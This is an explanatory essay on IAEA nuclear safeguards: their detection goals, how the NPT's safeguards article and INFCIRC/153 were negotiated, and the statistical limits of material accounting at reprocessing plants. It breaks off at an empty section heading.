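# Disputes over IAEA safeguards, why verification stalls treaty talks, and what this implies for AI agreements

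## What do IAEA safeguards promise to detect, and how do they work?

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) is an intergovernmental organisation in Vienna, founded in 1957 to spread the civilian use of nuclear energy and to check that it stayed civilian. These checks are called safeguards. They consist of accounting, monitoring and inspection, and they mainly cover nuclear material, which is the uranium and plutonium that can fuel a power station or, in the right form, a bomb.

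Most safeguards rest on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970. The United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), Britain, France and China joined as nuclear-weapon states because they had exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Every other member is a non-nuclear-weapon state. Article II (UN Office for Disarmament Affairs, *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*) bars non-nuclear-weapon states from acquiring or making nuclear weapons, and Article III requires them to accept IAEA safeguards so that others can check that they comply. The nuclear-weapon states have no comparable obligations, and this inequality made Article III hard to negotiate. All five have since voluntarily opened some civilian plants to the agency. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty, and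 the IAEA applies safeguards only to particular plants and materials there.

Article III leaves the details to a separate agreement between each state and the IAEA. The model for these agreements is INFCIRC/153, an IAEA document from the early 1970s, and an agreement based on it is called a comprehensive safeguards agreement. According to an article in the IAEA's own Bulletin, the state accepts safeguards on all nuclear material in all its peaceful activities, for the "exclusive purpose" of verifying that none of it goes into nuclear explosives. Because safeguards cover only peaceful activities, a state may take material out of them to fuel, say, a submarine reactor, provided that it first makes an arrangement with the agency and promises not to use the material for a weapon.

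### The objective and its numbers

INFCIRC/153 also has a technical objective, which a tutorial by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) quotes as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", together with deterrence of diversion "by the risk of early detection". Nearly every later argument about safeguards concerns one of these terms.

The IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines diversion as removing material from peaceful activities for nuclear explosives or "for purposes unknown". Because the definition includes unknown purposes, inspectors don't have to find a bomb or show that anyone is building one. They only need to show, for example, that plutonium has left a store and the state cannot account for where it went.

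A significant quantity is the approximate amount of nuclear material from which the IAEA cannot rule out that a state could make a nuclear explosive. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, reproduces the agency's current values and its warning not to read them as critical masses (the least material that will sustain a chain reaction). The values allow for material a state would lose in conversion and machining. A bomb can be made with less than a significant quantity. The Nagasaki bomb held roughly 6 kg of plutonium, while the significant quantity for plutonium is 8 kg.

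The agency also puts numbers on "timely". It bases its detection goals on estimates of conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn a given material into the metal parts of a weapon. Pure plutonium oxide would take one to three weeks. Plutonium inside spent reactor fuel would take one to three months, because the fuel is intensely radioactive and someone must first dissolve it and extract the plutonium by remote handling. Low-enriched uranium, which needs further enrichment, would take three months to a year.

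| Material | Significant quantity | Goal for detecting its diversion |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, separated | 8 kg | one month |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg | three months |
| Highly enriched uranium (20% U-235 or more), unirradiated | 25 kg of U-235 | one month |
| Low-enriched uranium (below 20% U-235) | 75 kg of U-235 | one year |

The uranium figures refer only to the mass of U-235, the isotope that fissions readily. At the 4 per cent enrichment typical of power-reactor fuel, almost 1.9 tonnes of uranium contains 75 kg of U-235.

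These goals are less binding than their precision suggests. INFCIRC/153 contains none of the figures. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, they came into use in 1977 as provisional guidelines, not requirements. The month allowed for separated plutonium is also longer than the agency's estimate of the conversion time, so a state with everything else ready could finish before the month was up. But the IAEA still uses the figures in practice. After inspectors lost access to Iran's enriched uranium in June 2025, the IAEA (2025) wrote to remind Iran that the agency's goal for one significant quantity of highly enriched uranium was one month.

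Deterrence has no number. The IAEA glossary calls it "essentially non-quantifiable" and assumes only that it rises with the agency's ability to detect.

### One batch of uranium, from declaration to spent fuel

Suppose a fuel factory in a non-nuclear-weapon state orders two tonnes of uranium enriched to 4 per cent. The batch contains 80 kg of U-235, slightly more than one significant quantity.

Before the uranium arrives, the state must send the IAEA design information on the factory, covering its layout, its process, and the points where material will enter, be held and leave. Inspectors then walk through the building and compare it with the drawings. The state originally had to supply this information normally at least 180 days before the first material came in, but under the current rule, known as modified Code 3.1, it must do so as soon as it decides to build.

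When the batch is delivered, the factory's operator records its weight and enrichment in the books. The state's nuclear authority compiles these records into accounting reports and sends them to the IAEA in Vienna, which can match them against the exporting country's report of the same shipment. About once a year, the operator stops production, cleans out the equipment and measures all the material on site. The measured amount never agrees exactly with the books because every measurement has some error. The difference is called "material unaccounted for".

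Inspectors visit to check these figures. They audit the records, count the containers, weigh and measure a sample of them with radiation detectors, and take small specimens for laboratory analysis. Repeating all this on every visit would be slow and expensive, so inspectors can seal a container once they have verified it, and mount cameras where material moves about. A seal shows whether someone has opened the container, though it can't prevent them from doing so. As long as the seals and camera records are intact, the agency has what it calls continuity of knowledge and can rely on the earlier measurement. Otherwise, it has to measure again.

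The uranium leaves the factory as fuel assemblies and goes into a reactor, where part of it turns into plutonium. After a few years the two tonnes contain about 20 kg of plutonium, more than two significant quantities, and the detection goal shortens from a year to three months. But the assemblies are large and easy to count. Inspectors check them in the cooling pond, with cameras running between visits, and seal the casks that later take them to dry storage.

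Inspectors have to look for misuse of a reactor as well as for missing material. The IAEA glossary gives the example of an operator who puts undeclared uranium targets into a safeguarded reactor, irradiates them and takes them out again. The state then has plutonium that was never recorded, and counting fuel assemblies would not reveal it because all the declared fuel is still there.

Safeguards on the batch end only when another state takes over responsibility for it, or when the agency determines that the material is used up, too diluted for any relevant use, or practically impossible to recover.

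### The yearly conclusion

Each year the IAEA draws a safeguards conclusion about each state from what it knows and reports it to its Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. For some states it concludes that *declared* nuclear material remained in peaceful activities, and for others that *all* nuclear material did, which implies that it also found no sign of undeclared material or activities anywhere in the country. It draws this broader conclusion only for states that have added an Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement of wider scope, to their comprehensive safeguards agreement.

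The agency's statement for 2025 covers 190 states. The Egyptian news outlet Sada El-Balad, in *الوكالة الذرية تكشف الحساب النووي للعالم*, reported its main figures: close to 3,000 verification visits to more than 1,400 nuclear facilities and other locations, and conclusions for 179 of the 190 states. Comprehensive agreements were in force in 182, and 138 of those also had an Additional Protocol. The broader conclusion went to 75. For another 63 with both agreements the agency was still evaluating whether undeclared material existed, and could vouch only for what they had declared. (The number of states moves as agreements come into force. Madden (2026), in *Viewpoint*, writing as an IAEA safeguards evaluator, put it at 192 by July 2026.)

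The IAEA's safeguards work in 2025 involved nearly 1,400 cameras, more than 24,000 verified seals, nearly 1,000 samples and over 2,800 commercial satellite images, according to an IAEA video described in Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). Nuclear Engineering International reported that inspectors spent just over 14,000 calendar days at nuclear sites in 2023, which works out at only about 38 people worldwide on an average day.

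### When there is no conclusion

When something is wrong, the IAEA often can neither clear a state nor establish that it diverted material. If the agency says it cannot conclude that nothing was diverted, it is describing the limits of its evidence. It would need separate evidence of what the state did to conclude that material was diverted.

For 2025, the IAEA did not reach a full conclusion for several states, for different reasons. Eleven had little or no nuclear material and still used an outdated version of the small quantities protocol, a simplified agreement for such states. That version limits inspection so much that the IAEA (2025) no longer draws any conclusion from it. Nobody suspects these countries of diversion because of this. In Ukraine, the agency could not reach some declared material for reasons outside the country's control, so it withheld the broader conclusion but reported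 no sign of a proliferation concern, according to the *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026).

Iran is the serious case. Israel and the United States attacked its nuclear sites in June 2025, the inspectors left, and Iran has since given them little access. In *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office, 2026), France, Germany, Britain and the United States complained that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025 about previously declared material it had been unable to verify, including 440 kg of highly enriched uranium. The agency does not know whether that material is under rubble, in a tunnel where Iran left it, or somewhere else, and it has not claimed that Iran diverted it.

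If the IAEA cannot tell whether a state has diverted nuclear material, that still has legal consequences, because the state must give the agency the means to find out. The agency's June report on Iran, *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), lists what a state must supply: accounting reports, design information, and access to check both. Under comprehensive agreements, the Board can act on a finding that the agency "is not able to verify" that there has been no diversion. The Board does not need proof of diversion, because requiring it would reward a state for denying access.

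The Board can also find a state in non-compliance, which means any violation of its safeguards agreement. A state can be in non-compliance for failing to report or cooperate, even if no material is missing. On 12 June 2025, the day before the first attacks, the Board found Iran in non-compliance for failing to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites. In the same resolution, it separately found that the agency could not verify non-diversion.

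The Board can refer a case to the UN Security Council, which can make binding demands and impose sanctions unless one of its five permanent members vetoes them. Those five are also the NPT's nuclear-weapon states. The Board referred Iran's case in 2006, and Council resolutions require Iran to suspend all enrichment. The IAEA reported in June 2026 that it could not tell whether Iran had done so.

### Three meanings of "adequate"

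Two people can both have their facts right and still disagree about whether safeguards work, because they are judging different tasks. One might point to a state that built a secret enrichment plant, while the other replies that none of that state's declared material ever went missing. Calling safeguards "adequate" can mean that they are adequate for any of at least three tasks.

Detecting diversion from declared plants is the safeguards task with the clearest standard. The significant quantities and detection goals apply to it, so an analyst can assess whether a plant's instruments are good enough, and its inspections frequent enough, to meet them. The goals are much easier to meet for sealed casks of spent fuel than at a factory handling tonnes of powder or liquid.

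Finding undeclared sites is a separate task, though the IAEA glossary lists it among the objectives for every state with a comprehensive agreement. Goals set in kilograms and months help little here, because nobody can calculate the chance of finding a building they don't suspect exists. For decades the agency concentrated on declared plants, and it began to assess each state's nuclear activities as a whole only in the 1990s, after undeclared material and activities had been found in some states with comprehensive agreements. The agency draws the broader conclusion for 75 of the 182 states with such agreements, which gives some idea of how much more evidence this task requires.

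Inspectors don't control whether governments act on a finding in time. Detection within a month is useful if governments can act on the warning, but the technical goals don't allow for the weeks or years that governments may take to agree. In June 2025 the Board passed a resolution on failures to cooperate that it dated back to 2019. This case is an imperfect test of how quickly detection leads to action, because the dispute was over undeclared material and activities. The Board might move faster after a recent theft from a declared store. Still, the case shows that six years can pass between the start of a violation and a formal finding, even before the Security Council debates it.

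## Why was the safeguards article the hardest part of the NPT to agree?

American and Soviet diplomats in Geneva wrote Article III, the NPT's safeguards article, between 1965 and January 1968. Their talks stalled over who would inspect West Germany. In 1970 and 1971, a committee in Vienna worked out the details, set out in INFCIRC/153, and argued over how much inspectors needed to see.

*Brief History of NPT Safeguards Article* (Bunn, 2006) recounts the first negotiation from the perspective of George Bunn, who led the American side in the informal talks that produced the text. He is describing his own success, though he relied more on declassified cables and other records than on memory. By his account, verification was the biggest issue still open in 1966. The ban on giving weapons or designs to another country looked almost impossible to check. Bunn asks how inspectors could have established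 that the Soviet Union gave China nothing before China's first nuclear test, if the treaty had been in force in 1964. Reactors and nuclear material were easier to check because the IAEA already inspected them where governments allowed it.

### Who would inspect West Germany?

Euratom, the Common Market's nuclear agency, inspected plants in its six member countries (France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg). The Soviet Union regarded this as self-inspection, and it was afraid of West Germany getting nuclear weapons. *The Principles of Nuclear Control* (Ozga, 2001), a doctoral thesis on the history of safeguards, traces this alarm to a West German decision in late 1963 to order several American reactors. The Soviet Union came to insist on IAEA inspectors in every Euratom country except France, which it accepted as a nuclear-weapon state.

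West Germany and Italy opposed IAEA inspection. Euratom's members worried about espionage, since an IAEA inspector might be a Soviet citizen. They also thought their own system was technically better than the IAEA's and saw no reason to accept two sets of inspectors. Another attraction of Euratom was that it covered the French nuclear industry, which would escape inspection under the NPT. According to Bunn, West Germany and Italy also objected because they were unsure whether they wanted to give up the right to acquire nuclear weapons someday. Belgium and the Netherlands were more willing to accept some IAEA inspection.

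Euratom's inspectors may well have been better, but this didn't answer the Soviet objection. Safeguards on West German plants were supposed to reassure the Soviet Union, among others, but the Soviet Union had no reason to trust its adversaries to inspect one another. Ozga cites the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman, who argued in 1970 that a regional system could be technically effective and still fail to convince outsiders.

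The United States wanted the Euratom countries in the treaty and was content with their safeguards, which it had helped to design. Its first draft, in August 1965, therefore asked each party only to "cooperate in facilitating the application of" safeguards by the IAEA or "equivalent international safeguards", which allowed Euratom countries to keep their own system. The head of the US delegation admitted to the conference that the article contained no precise obligations. A Soviet draft the following month had no safeguards requirement. According to Ozga, the Soviet Union began to support safeguards in 1966, but only for non-nuclear-weapon states.

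The American and Soviet positions on safeguards were incompatible. Some State Department officials, concerned about relations with West Germany and Italy, proposed a treaty without inspection, and the 1966 US draft left out the inspection article. By 1967 both delegations' instructions allowed them to agree on other parts of the treaty, and that August they presented a joint draft with the safeguards article blank.

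### How the deadlock broke

One of the two ideas that got the talks moving came from the deputy director of the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, who compared Euratom to a company that keeps its own books and has outside accountants check them periodically. Euratom's inspectors would continue the basic inspections, and IAEA inspectors would check their work to verify that Euratom's system was adequate. The Soviet Union would get an outside check, while the Euratom countries would keep their own inspectorate and face much less inspection by the IAEA.

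American officials put this idea to experts from the Euratom countries, who could not agree among themselves, and West Germany and Italy did not change their minds. The other idea came from Roland Timerbaev of the Soviet delegation, who suggested that states should be able to accept IAEA safeguards "either individually or together with other states". This wording would let Euratom's members make one joint agreement with the IAEA, and the treaty would not have to name Euratom or recognise its safeguards as equivalent to the IAEA's.

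Bunn and Timerbaev had got to know each other on walks in the mountains near Geneva. In informal talks with two people from each delegation, the Americans proposed a draft that combined both ideas with language from the Latin American nuclear-weapon-free-zone treaty and the IAEA's existing standards. The Soviet pair asked for changes, but neither side had authority to agree to any of it. The Americans could not consult Washington first because they were under instructions not to go beyond the existing US position.

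So they agreed that the Americans would report the text to Washington as a Soviet draft, and the Soviet diplomats would report it to Moscow as an American one. The American cables went to many officials, including some who, for Euratom's sake, opposed any change of position. These officials now had what looked like a Soviet offer to consider. Had they known where the text came from, they might have disciplined the delegation for disobedience. William Foster, the head of the US delegation, privately told Secretary of State Dean Rusk what had really happened.

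NATO's members then reviewed the text and obtained changes. Euratom never reached a consensus on any version. The United States and the Soviet Union presented the agreed article to the Geneva conference on 18 January 1968.

The article left open what an IAEA inspector could do inside a Euratom plant. Negotiators accepted Timerbaev's phrase partly because it left that dispute for later talks, in which the Euratom countries would have more leverage.

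### Ratification as leverage

All of Euratom's members except France signed the treaty, but they delayed ratifying it until they had safeguards rules they could accept. If the safeguards talks went badly, they could stay out of the treaty, which would be worth much less to the Soviet Union without West Germany.

Ozga writes that in October 1967 Euratom set four conditions for taking part. The treaty had to depend on a satisfactory arrangement between Euratom and the IAEA, controls had to apply to nuclear material and not to facilities, the IAEA had to verify Euratom's controls without controlling plants directly, and supplies of nuclear material had to be secure in the meantime. In November 1969 West Germany added that safeguards should follow the flow of material at "strategic points", a method developed at its Karlsruhe research centre that nobody had yet proved effective. The Soviet Union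 had originally rejected strategic points, but accepted them after the West Germans convinced it that they would not join otherwise.

The IAEA's Board set up a Safeguards Committee in the spring of 1970 to write the model agreement. *The Negotiation of the IAEA-EURATOM NPT Safeguards Arrangements in Western Europe* (Howlett, 1990) says the Board wanted the committee to represent as many opinions as possible. The committee met from June 1970 to March 1971. *Safeguards* (Ungerer, 1971), an account by West Germany's representative in Vienna, counts 82 sessions and compares the task to squaring a circle. Some states with little nuclear industry wanted simply to apply the agency's existing system. The industrial states wanted new rules, and those outside Euratom, including Japan, also wanted the same treatment as its members.

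### The limits in INFCIRC/153

The committee's text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States Required* (1972), greatly extended the earlier system, which covered only particular plants and materials. But it also restricts how the agency may apply safeguards.

| Subject | What states obtained | What the agency kept |
|---|---|---|
| Information | The agency may require only the minimum it needs, and must study sensitive designs on the state's premises if asked | It may ask the state to clarify or expand any report |
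| Routine access | Inspectors may go only to agreed strategic points and to the accounting records | It may seek wider access through a "special inspection" |
| Secrets | The agency must protect commercial and industrial secrets, and may share details only with the Board and staff who need them | It may publish summaries if the Board and the states concerned agree |
| Interference | Inspectors may not operate a plant or direct its staff | They may ask the operator to carry out an operation |
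| Choice of inspectors | The state can reject individual inspectors and have its officials accompany the rest | The Board can take up repeated refusals |
| Notice of routine visits | At least 24 hours for the most sensitive plants and stores, a week elsewhere | It may make some visits without notice |

A strategic point is a place where inspectors can measure or watch material as it passes. In a fuel factory, one might be the scales where uranium powder arrives and another the store where finished assemblies wait for shipment. Together, the points should give the agency all the information it needs, and inspectors can leave the machinery in between alone. Under the earlier rules, Ozga notes, inspectors could go anywhere in a plant they were inspecting. The new system reached many more plants, but inspectors on a routine visit could see less of each one.

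The text also caps the amount of routine inspection. A plant gets at most one routine inspection a year if neither its stock nor its annual throughput exceeds five "effective kilograms", a unit that gives more weight to more dangerous material. For plutonium it is simply the weight. For enriched uranium it is the weight multiplied by the square of the enrichment, so the two tonnes of 4 per cent uranium in the earlier example come to

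2,000 kg × 0.04² = 3.2 effective kilograms.

A factory that handled only this batch in a year would get no more than one routine inspection, even though the batch contains more than a significant quantity. One inspection a year is just enough to meet the one-year detection goal that the agency later adopted for low-enriched uranium. The cap is higher for dangerous material. It is 50 inspector-days a year for each reactor, but at least 450 for a larger plant, other than a reactor or sealed store, that handles plutonium or uranium enriched above 5 per cent.

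The committee rejected further limits on safeguards that industrial states had asked for. Japan wanted to abolish unannounced visits and have inspectors check the state's own instruments and seals instead of installing theirs. Italy wanted to keep blueprints out of the design information. West Germany wanted inspectors to stay at the strategic points unless abnormal losses had been reported and they could justify going elsewhere.

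Euratom and its members still needed their own agreement with the IAEA, which they signed in Brussels on 5 April 1973. In *IAEA/EURATOM Agreement*, the IAEA official Fischer called it the most important agreement yet concluded for carrying out NPT safeguards.

### The case for the limits

Ungerer defends the result by arguing that if the talks had failed, several countries would have found it difficult or impossible to ratify the NPT and so would have had no comprehensive safeguards. Stricter rules might have had the same effect. Ozga quotes the lawyer Mason Willrich, who wrote in 1968 that full verification of the treaty would require access to every place under suspicion, and that many states would probably find this unacceptable.

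Governments also had commercial reasons to resist inspections. In the late 1960s they expected nuclear power to become an enormous export industry, and inspectors would see processes, such as enrichment, that were worth a great deal to foreign competitors. Even I. P. Morokhov, the Soviet governor on the IAEA Board, praised the committee in the same issue of the IAEA Bulletin for restricting the agency to the minimum of data and protecting industrial secrets.

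The nuclear-weapon states' exemption made this argument much harder to dismiss. A West German reactor builder would bear the inconvenience of inspection and the risk to its secrets, while its American, British and Soviet rivals would not. Non-nuclear-weapon states proposed extending safeguards to the nuclear-weapon states' civil plants, and even to their military ones, but failed to get either into the treaty. The nuclear-weapon states replied that inspecting their civil plants would be pointless while they made weapons elsewhere. This was correct about security but didn't address the commercial disadvantage. The United States and Britain eventually acknowledged that disadvantage by offering to put their civil plants under safeguards, except those connected with national security. The Soviet Union refused inspection even of its civil plants.

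Frank Aiken, the Irish foreign minister whose UN resolutions began the campaign for the treaty, had rejected the complaint of discrimination years before. According to the lecture notes *International Nuclear Controls* (2021), he thought non-nuclear-weapon states should welcome inspection as a trial run for the inspections that superpower disarmament would need. This argument works only if disarmament follows, and the treaty as signed committed the nuclear-weapon states only to negotiate about disarmament in good faith, without setting a deadline or providing for inspectors.

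The exemption weakened inspection everywhere, because states that were not exempt wanted as little of it as possible. The non-nuclear-weapon states also wanted equal treatment among themselves. Japan would not accept closer inspection than West Germany, so the system devised for Euratom, in which the IAEA verifies accounts kept by others, became the general rule for individual states. But a national authority is less independent than Euratom, whose inspectors answered to a body of six countries, because it answers to the government that might be diverting material. The IAEA's own measurements, which INFCIRC/153 also requires, have to compensate for this.

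### The case that they weakened detection

Hungary warned the committee that too much stress on minimising verification could make safeguards less effective. Ozga develops this argument at length, objecting mainly that the limits on verification kept the agency ignorant.

The IAEA lacked some of this information because states had weeks to report it. A state must report changes in its stock of nuclear material within 30 days of the end of the month in which they occur, so it can report a shipment made on 1 March as late as 30 April. That is about twice as long as the earlier rules allowed, and longer than the month in which the agency later aimed to detect a diversion of separated plutonium. The delay matters less at plants that inspectors visit often, because they can read the books there. A more serious gap was that the state's duties were tied to nuclear material. Exporters did not have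 to tell the IAEA about sales of nuclear equipment, and a state could build much of a plant before it owed the agency any information about it.

The committee gave very little thought to undeclared material. Italy's governor said he could not conceive of the agency having to deal with material a state had not declared. The committee also rejected a proposal to let the agency use all available information about where nuclear material was. Australia objected that a hostile neighbour might give the agency false reports and set off something like a police investigation. American representatives told an IAEA official that the agency did not need to search for clandestine work, because the United States would pass on information when necessary. Under that arrangement, the agency would depend on what one government chose to tell it about the most dangerous cases.

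Ozga judges the outcome against the control plans of the 1940s, above all the Baruch Plan, which would have had an international authority manage nuclear energy itself. Any system of national plants and visiting inspectors looks weak by that standard, but governments had already rejected international management. A more useful question is which limits the industrial states really needed before they would ratify. They probably needed protection for commercial secrets, which weakened detection only slightly as long as the strategic points were well chosen. It is much harder to see why a West German or Japanese firm needed the agency to ignore evidence about undeclared sites. Australia's worry about planted information was reasonable, but the agency could have addressed it by checking its sources.

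The text did give inspectors a way to go beyond the strategic points. If the agency considers a state's information inadequate, it may seek a special inspection, which can include places outside the routine list. It must first consult the state and get its agreement to the extra access. If the state refuses, the dispute can go to the Board or to arbitration, and the Board can demand immediate action if it decides the matter is essential and urgent. This power was wide enough to cover a secret plant, but the agency would need some reason to suspect one, and under these rules most of its information came from the state itself.

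## Can inspectors tell a diversion from a measurement error?

At a plant they can enter, inspectors have to decide whether a gap between the recorded and measured stock means that someone took material or only that the measurements were slightly off. This is fairly easy at a store of sealed containers. At a large plant that handles plutonium as liquid or powder, accounting alone can't reliably reveal the loss of one significant quantity, or even of ten. Critics of the IAEA and people who worked on its safeguards mostly agree about this, but they disagree about how far cameras, seals and better accounting can make up for it.

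The problem arises at very few plants. Kuperman, Sokolow and Lyman (2014), in *Can the IAEA Safeguard Fuel-Cycle Facilities*, counted five commercial reprocessing plants in operation and three plants that made mixed-oxide (MOX) fuel. Reprocessing plants dissolve spent fuel and extract its plutonium, and MOX plants turn that plutonium into fuel by blending plutonium and uranium oxides. Some are in nuclear-weapon states, where IAEA safeguards are voluntary. But a large reprocessing plant can separate about 8,000 kg of plutonium a year, or a thousand significant quantities, so a very small percentage error can hide enough plutonium for a bomb.

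### The smallest loss that accounting can find

Written out, material unaccounted for (MUF) is

MUF = (opening stock + receipts − shipments) − closing stock

Suppose a fuel factory starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 500 kg and ships 480 kg. According to its books, it should hold 120 kg. If the staff clean out the equipment and measure 117 kg, the material unaccounted for (MUF) is 3 kg. If they measure 122 kg, MUF is minus 2 kg. The factory can't create plutonium, so a negative figure has to come from errors in measurement or bookkeeping.

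Inspectors can raise a false alarm or miss a real loss. According to Kuperman and colleagues, the IAEA's outside advisers recommended a 90 to 95 per cent chance of detecting a diversion and a false-alarm rate below 5 per cent. Using 95 and 5 per cent as the targets, one can calculate how large a loss must be for accounting to detect it.

Let σ be the relative error of the measurements and A the amount of material that passes through the plant between inventories. The typical error in MUF is then σA kilograms. If nothing is missing, MUF varies around zero. Assuming that the errors follow the usual bell curve, MUF will exceed 1.645σA only 5 per cent of the time, so inspectors who set the alarm there get a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. If someone has removed material, MUF varies around the amount removed. For the alarm to go off 95 per cent of the time, that amount has to be another 1.645σA above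 the alarm level. The smallest loss that meets both targets, which the IAEA calls E, is therefore

E = 2 × 1.645 × σA = 3.29σA

### Miller's calculation for Rokkasho

In 1990 Marvin Miller, of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, applied this formula to the reprocessing plant that Japan was planning at Rokkasho, in the north of its main island. Lyman (2005), in *Can Nuclear Fuel Production in Iran And Elsewhere Be Safeguarded Against Diversion*, retells the calculation and argues that it still held fifteen years later. (Edwin Lyman is a scientist at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American advocacy group, and a co-author of the 2014 paper.)

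Rokkasho was to process 800 tonnes of spent fuel a year. Miller used an error of 1 per cent, the international standard for reprocessing plants at the time, and one inventory a year. He got an E of 246 kg of plutonium, more than 30 significant quantities. This implies a throughput of about 7,480 kg:

E = 3.29 × 0.01 × 7,480 kg ≈ 246 kg

Inspectors would catch some losses below 246 kg. The alarm level is half of E, or 123 kg, and a loss of exactly that size would set off the alarm half the time. But an 8 kg loss is only about a tenth of the typical error of 75 kg, so it would set off the alarm about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 5 per cent when nothing is missing. Inspectors could lower the alarm level to 8 kg and catch an 8 kg loss half the time, but they would then get an alarm in nearly half of the years when nothing was missing.

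One remedy is to draw up the balance more often, so that less material passes through between inventories. With monthly balances and the same 1 per cent error, E falls to about 20 kg. But twelve tests a year, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, give a 46 per cent chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm a year. Inspectors can raise the alarm level to avoid this, but then they lose some of the added sensitivity.

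| | One balance a year | Monthly balances | Monthly balances, stricter alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium passing through per balance | 7,480 kg | 623 kg | 623 kg |
| Alarm level | 123 kg | 10 kg | 16 kg |
| E | 246 kg | 20 kg | 27 kg |
| Chance that an 8 kg loss within one period raises the alarm | 6% | 36% | 9% |
| Chance of at least one false alarm in a year | 5% | 46% | 5% |

The simple model overstates the benefit of monthly balances. It treats the error as a fixed share of throughput, so shortening the interval always helps. But each balance also requires measuring the material inside the plant, and the error in that measurement doesn't shrink with the interval. The model also treats each month's errors as independent. In practice, a scale that reads slightly heavy in January will probably read slightly heavy in February, and such errors build up over the year instead of cancelling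 out. The table covers only losses within a single period, whereas the IAEA also wants to detect gradual losses within a year of their start. Finally, the model assumes that the operator reports its figures honestly. Inspectors have to test this with their own measurements, which also contain errors.

The model also understates what safeguards can detect. It treats each material balance separately, although statisticians can learn more from a whole series, and it leaves out cameras, seals and inspectors' knowledge of how the plant works.

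### Can better accounting close the gap?

James Lovett, who had coordinated the IAEA's research on safeguards for reprocessing, argued in Physics and Society (1990) that the safeguards of the time were not effective but could be, and that the remaining obstacles were more political than technical. He considered the 1 per cent error out of date. Other estimates ranged from 0.2 to 0.4 per cent. At 0.3 per cent, a yearly balance at a large plant would have an E of about 75 kg, which is much lower than 246 kg but still equal to about nine significant quantities.

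Lovett relied on near-real-time accounting for the rest of the improvement. At any moment, most of the plutonium in a reprocessing plant is in storage tanks between process stages. Staff can measure the volume and concentration of the liquid in these tanks and estimate the rest of the plutonium, so they can draw up a balance every few days, or 40 or 50 times a year, without stopping the plant. Statisticians then plot the running total of material unaccounted for (MUF) and look for a change in its slope, which is easier to spot than one unusual value.

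Lovett cited an estimate that this method could detect a loss of 18 kg with weekly balances, or 24 kg over a year, even at 1 per cent error. The simple model gives an E of only about 5 kg for a weekly balance. Much of the difference probably comes from the error in measuring the material inside the plant, which the simple model leaves out. Lovett expected that cutting the measurement error to 0.3 per cent would lower the detectable loss to 8 kg, but he admitted that the calculation was not strictly correct.

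Lyman points out that in 2001 the IAEA still listed 1 per cent as the expected measurement error for a reprocessing plant, so its standards did not show the hoped-for fall. He also notes that a full inventory of a large plant takes about a week, including cleaning out the equipment, so nobody could do one every week. Near-real-time accounting therefore depends on measuring plutonium while it is still in the process, and its value depends on how good those measurements are.

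Designers can also make a plant's plutonium easier to account for. Harms, Mullen and colleagues (1981), in *Design Features to Facilitate IAEA Safeguards at Mixed-Oxide Fuel Fabrication Plants*, modelled fuel plants of different sizes for the American nuclear regulator. Plants handling up to about 1,500 kg of plutonium a year could generally meet the IAEA's goals for detecting a sudden diversion. A plant of that size could not meet the goals for a gradual diversion until the researchers changed how it took measurements. One change was to use the same method to measure the plutonium powder coming in and the fuel pellets going out. If that method reads 0.5 per cent too high, it adds 7.5 kg to the measurement of 1,500 kg of incoming plutonium. It adds nearly as much to the outgoing measurement, so most of the error cancels when accountants subtract one from the other.

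The design changes would have added several per cent to the cost of the plant. Harms and colleagues concluded that plants handling 8,000 to 10,000 kg a year would need much wider surveillance to support accounting. They proposed enclosing all the plutonium, scrap and waste in one continuous barrier with as few openings as possible. Instruments or seals would monitor the openings, and an inspector would have to be present whenever anyone broke a seal.

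Cameras and seals are the usual reply to Miller's figures, and they do help. A camera can record that someone opened a tank even if nobody knows exactly how much plutonium is in it. Design checks also help, because inspectors who know every pipe in a plant know where to put their equipment. But Kuperman and colleagues object that a reprocessing plant has too many pipes, valves, pumps and tanks for cameras and seals to cover all of them. It is also hard to quantify how much assurance these measures give, because an accountant can calculate that a balance would catch a certain loss 95 per cent of the time, but no comparable formula exists for a set of cameras.

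### Counting containers

Once plutonium is in sealed containers, inspectors can count the containers and check a random sample. Measurement error then matters much less, if each check shows clearly whether the contents are there. The main question is how many containers to check.

Suppose a store holds N containers and d of them are empty. If inspectors check n containers at random, the chance that a particular empty one escapes is 1 − n/N. The chance that all d escape is roughly (1 − n/N) raised to the power d. If β is the chance of missing a diversion that inspectors are willing to accept, then

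n ≈ N(1 − β^(1/d))

Take a store of 400 containers with 2 kg of plutonium in each. Anyone who removes 8 kg has to empty four of them, so d is 4. To find at least one of the four with 95 per cent probability, inspectors need to check

n ≈ 400 × (1 − 0.05^(1/4)) ≈ 211 containers

This is more than half the store. If inspectors accepted a 50 per cent chance, 64 checks would be enough. Large diversions are much easier to find because they leave more containers empty. With 40 empty, 29 checks give a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them.

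The rule holds for any large set of separate objects, such as fuel assemblies or AI chips. It doesn't cover small shortfalls in many containers, which a quick check might miss, so inspectors combine many quick checks with a few precise measurements.

Measuring 211 containers on every visit would take a long time, but seals let inspectors skip most of this work. Harms and colleagues estimated that sealable containers for pellet trays, a vault that inspectors could walk through and a few similar features would together save 100 to 200 inspector-days a year at a fuel plant.

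### What happened when the books did not balance

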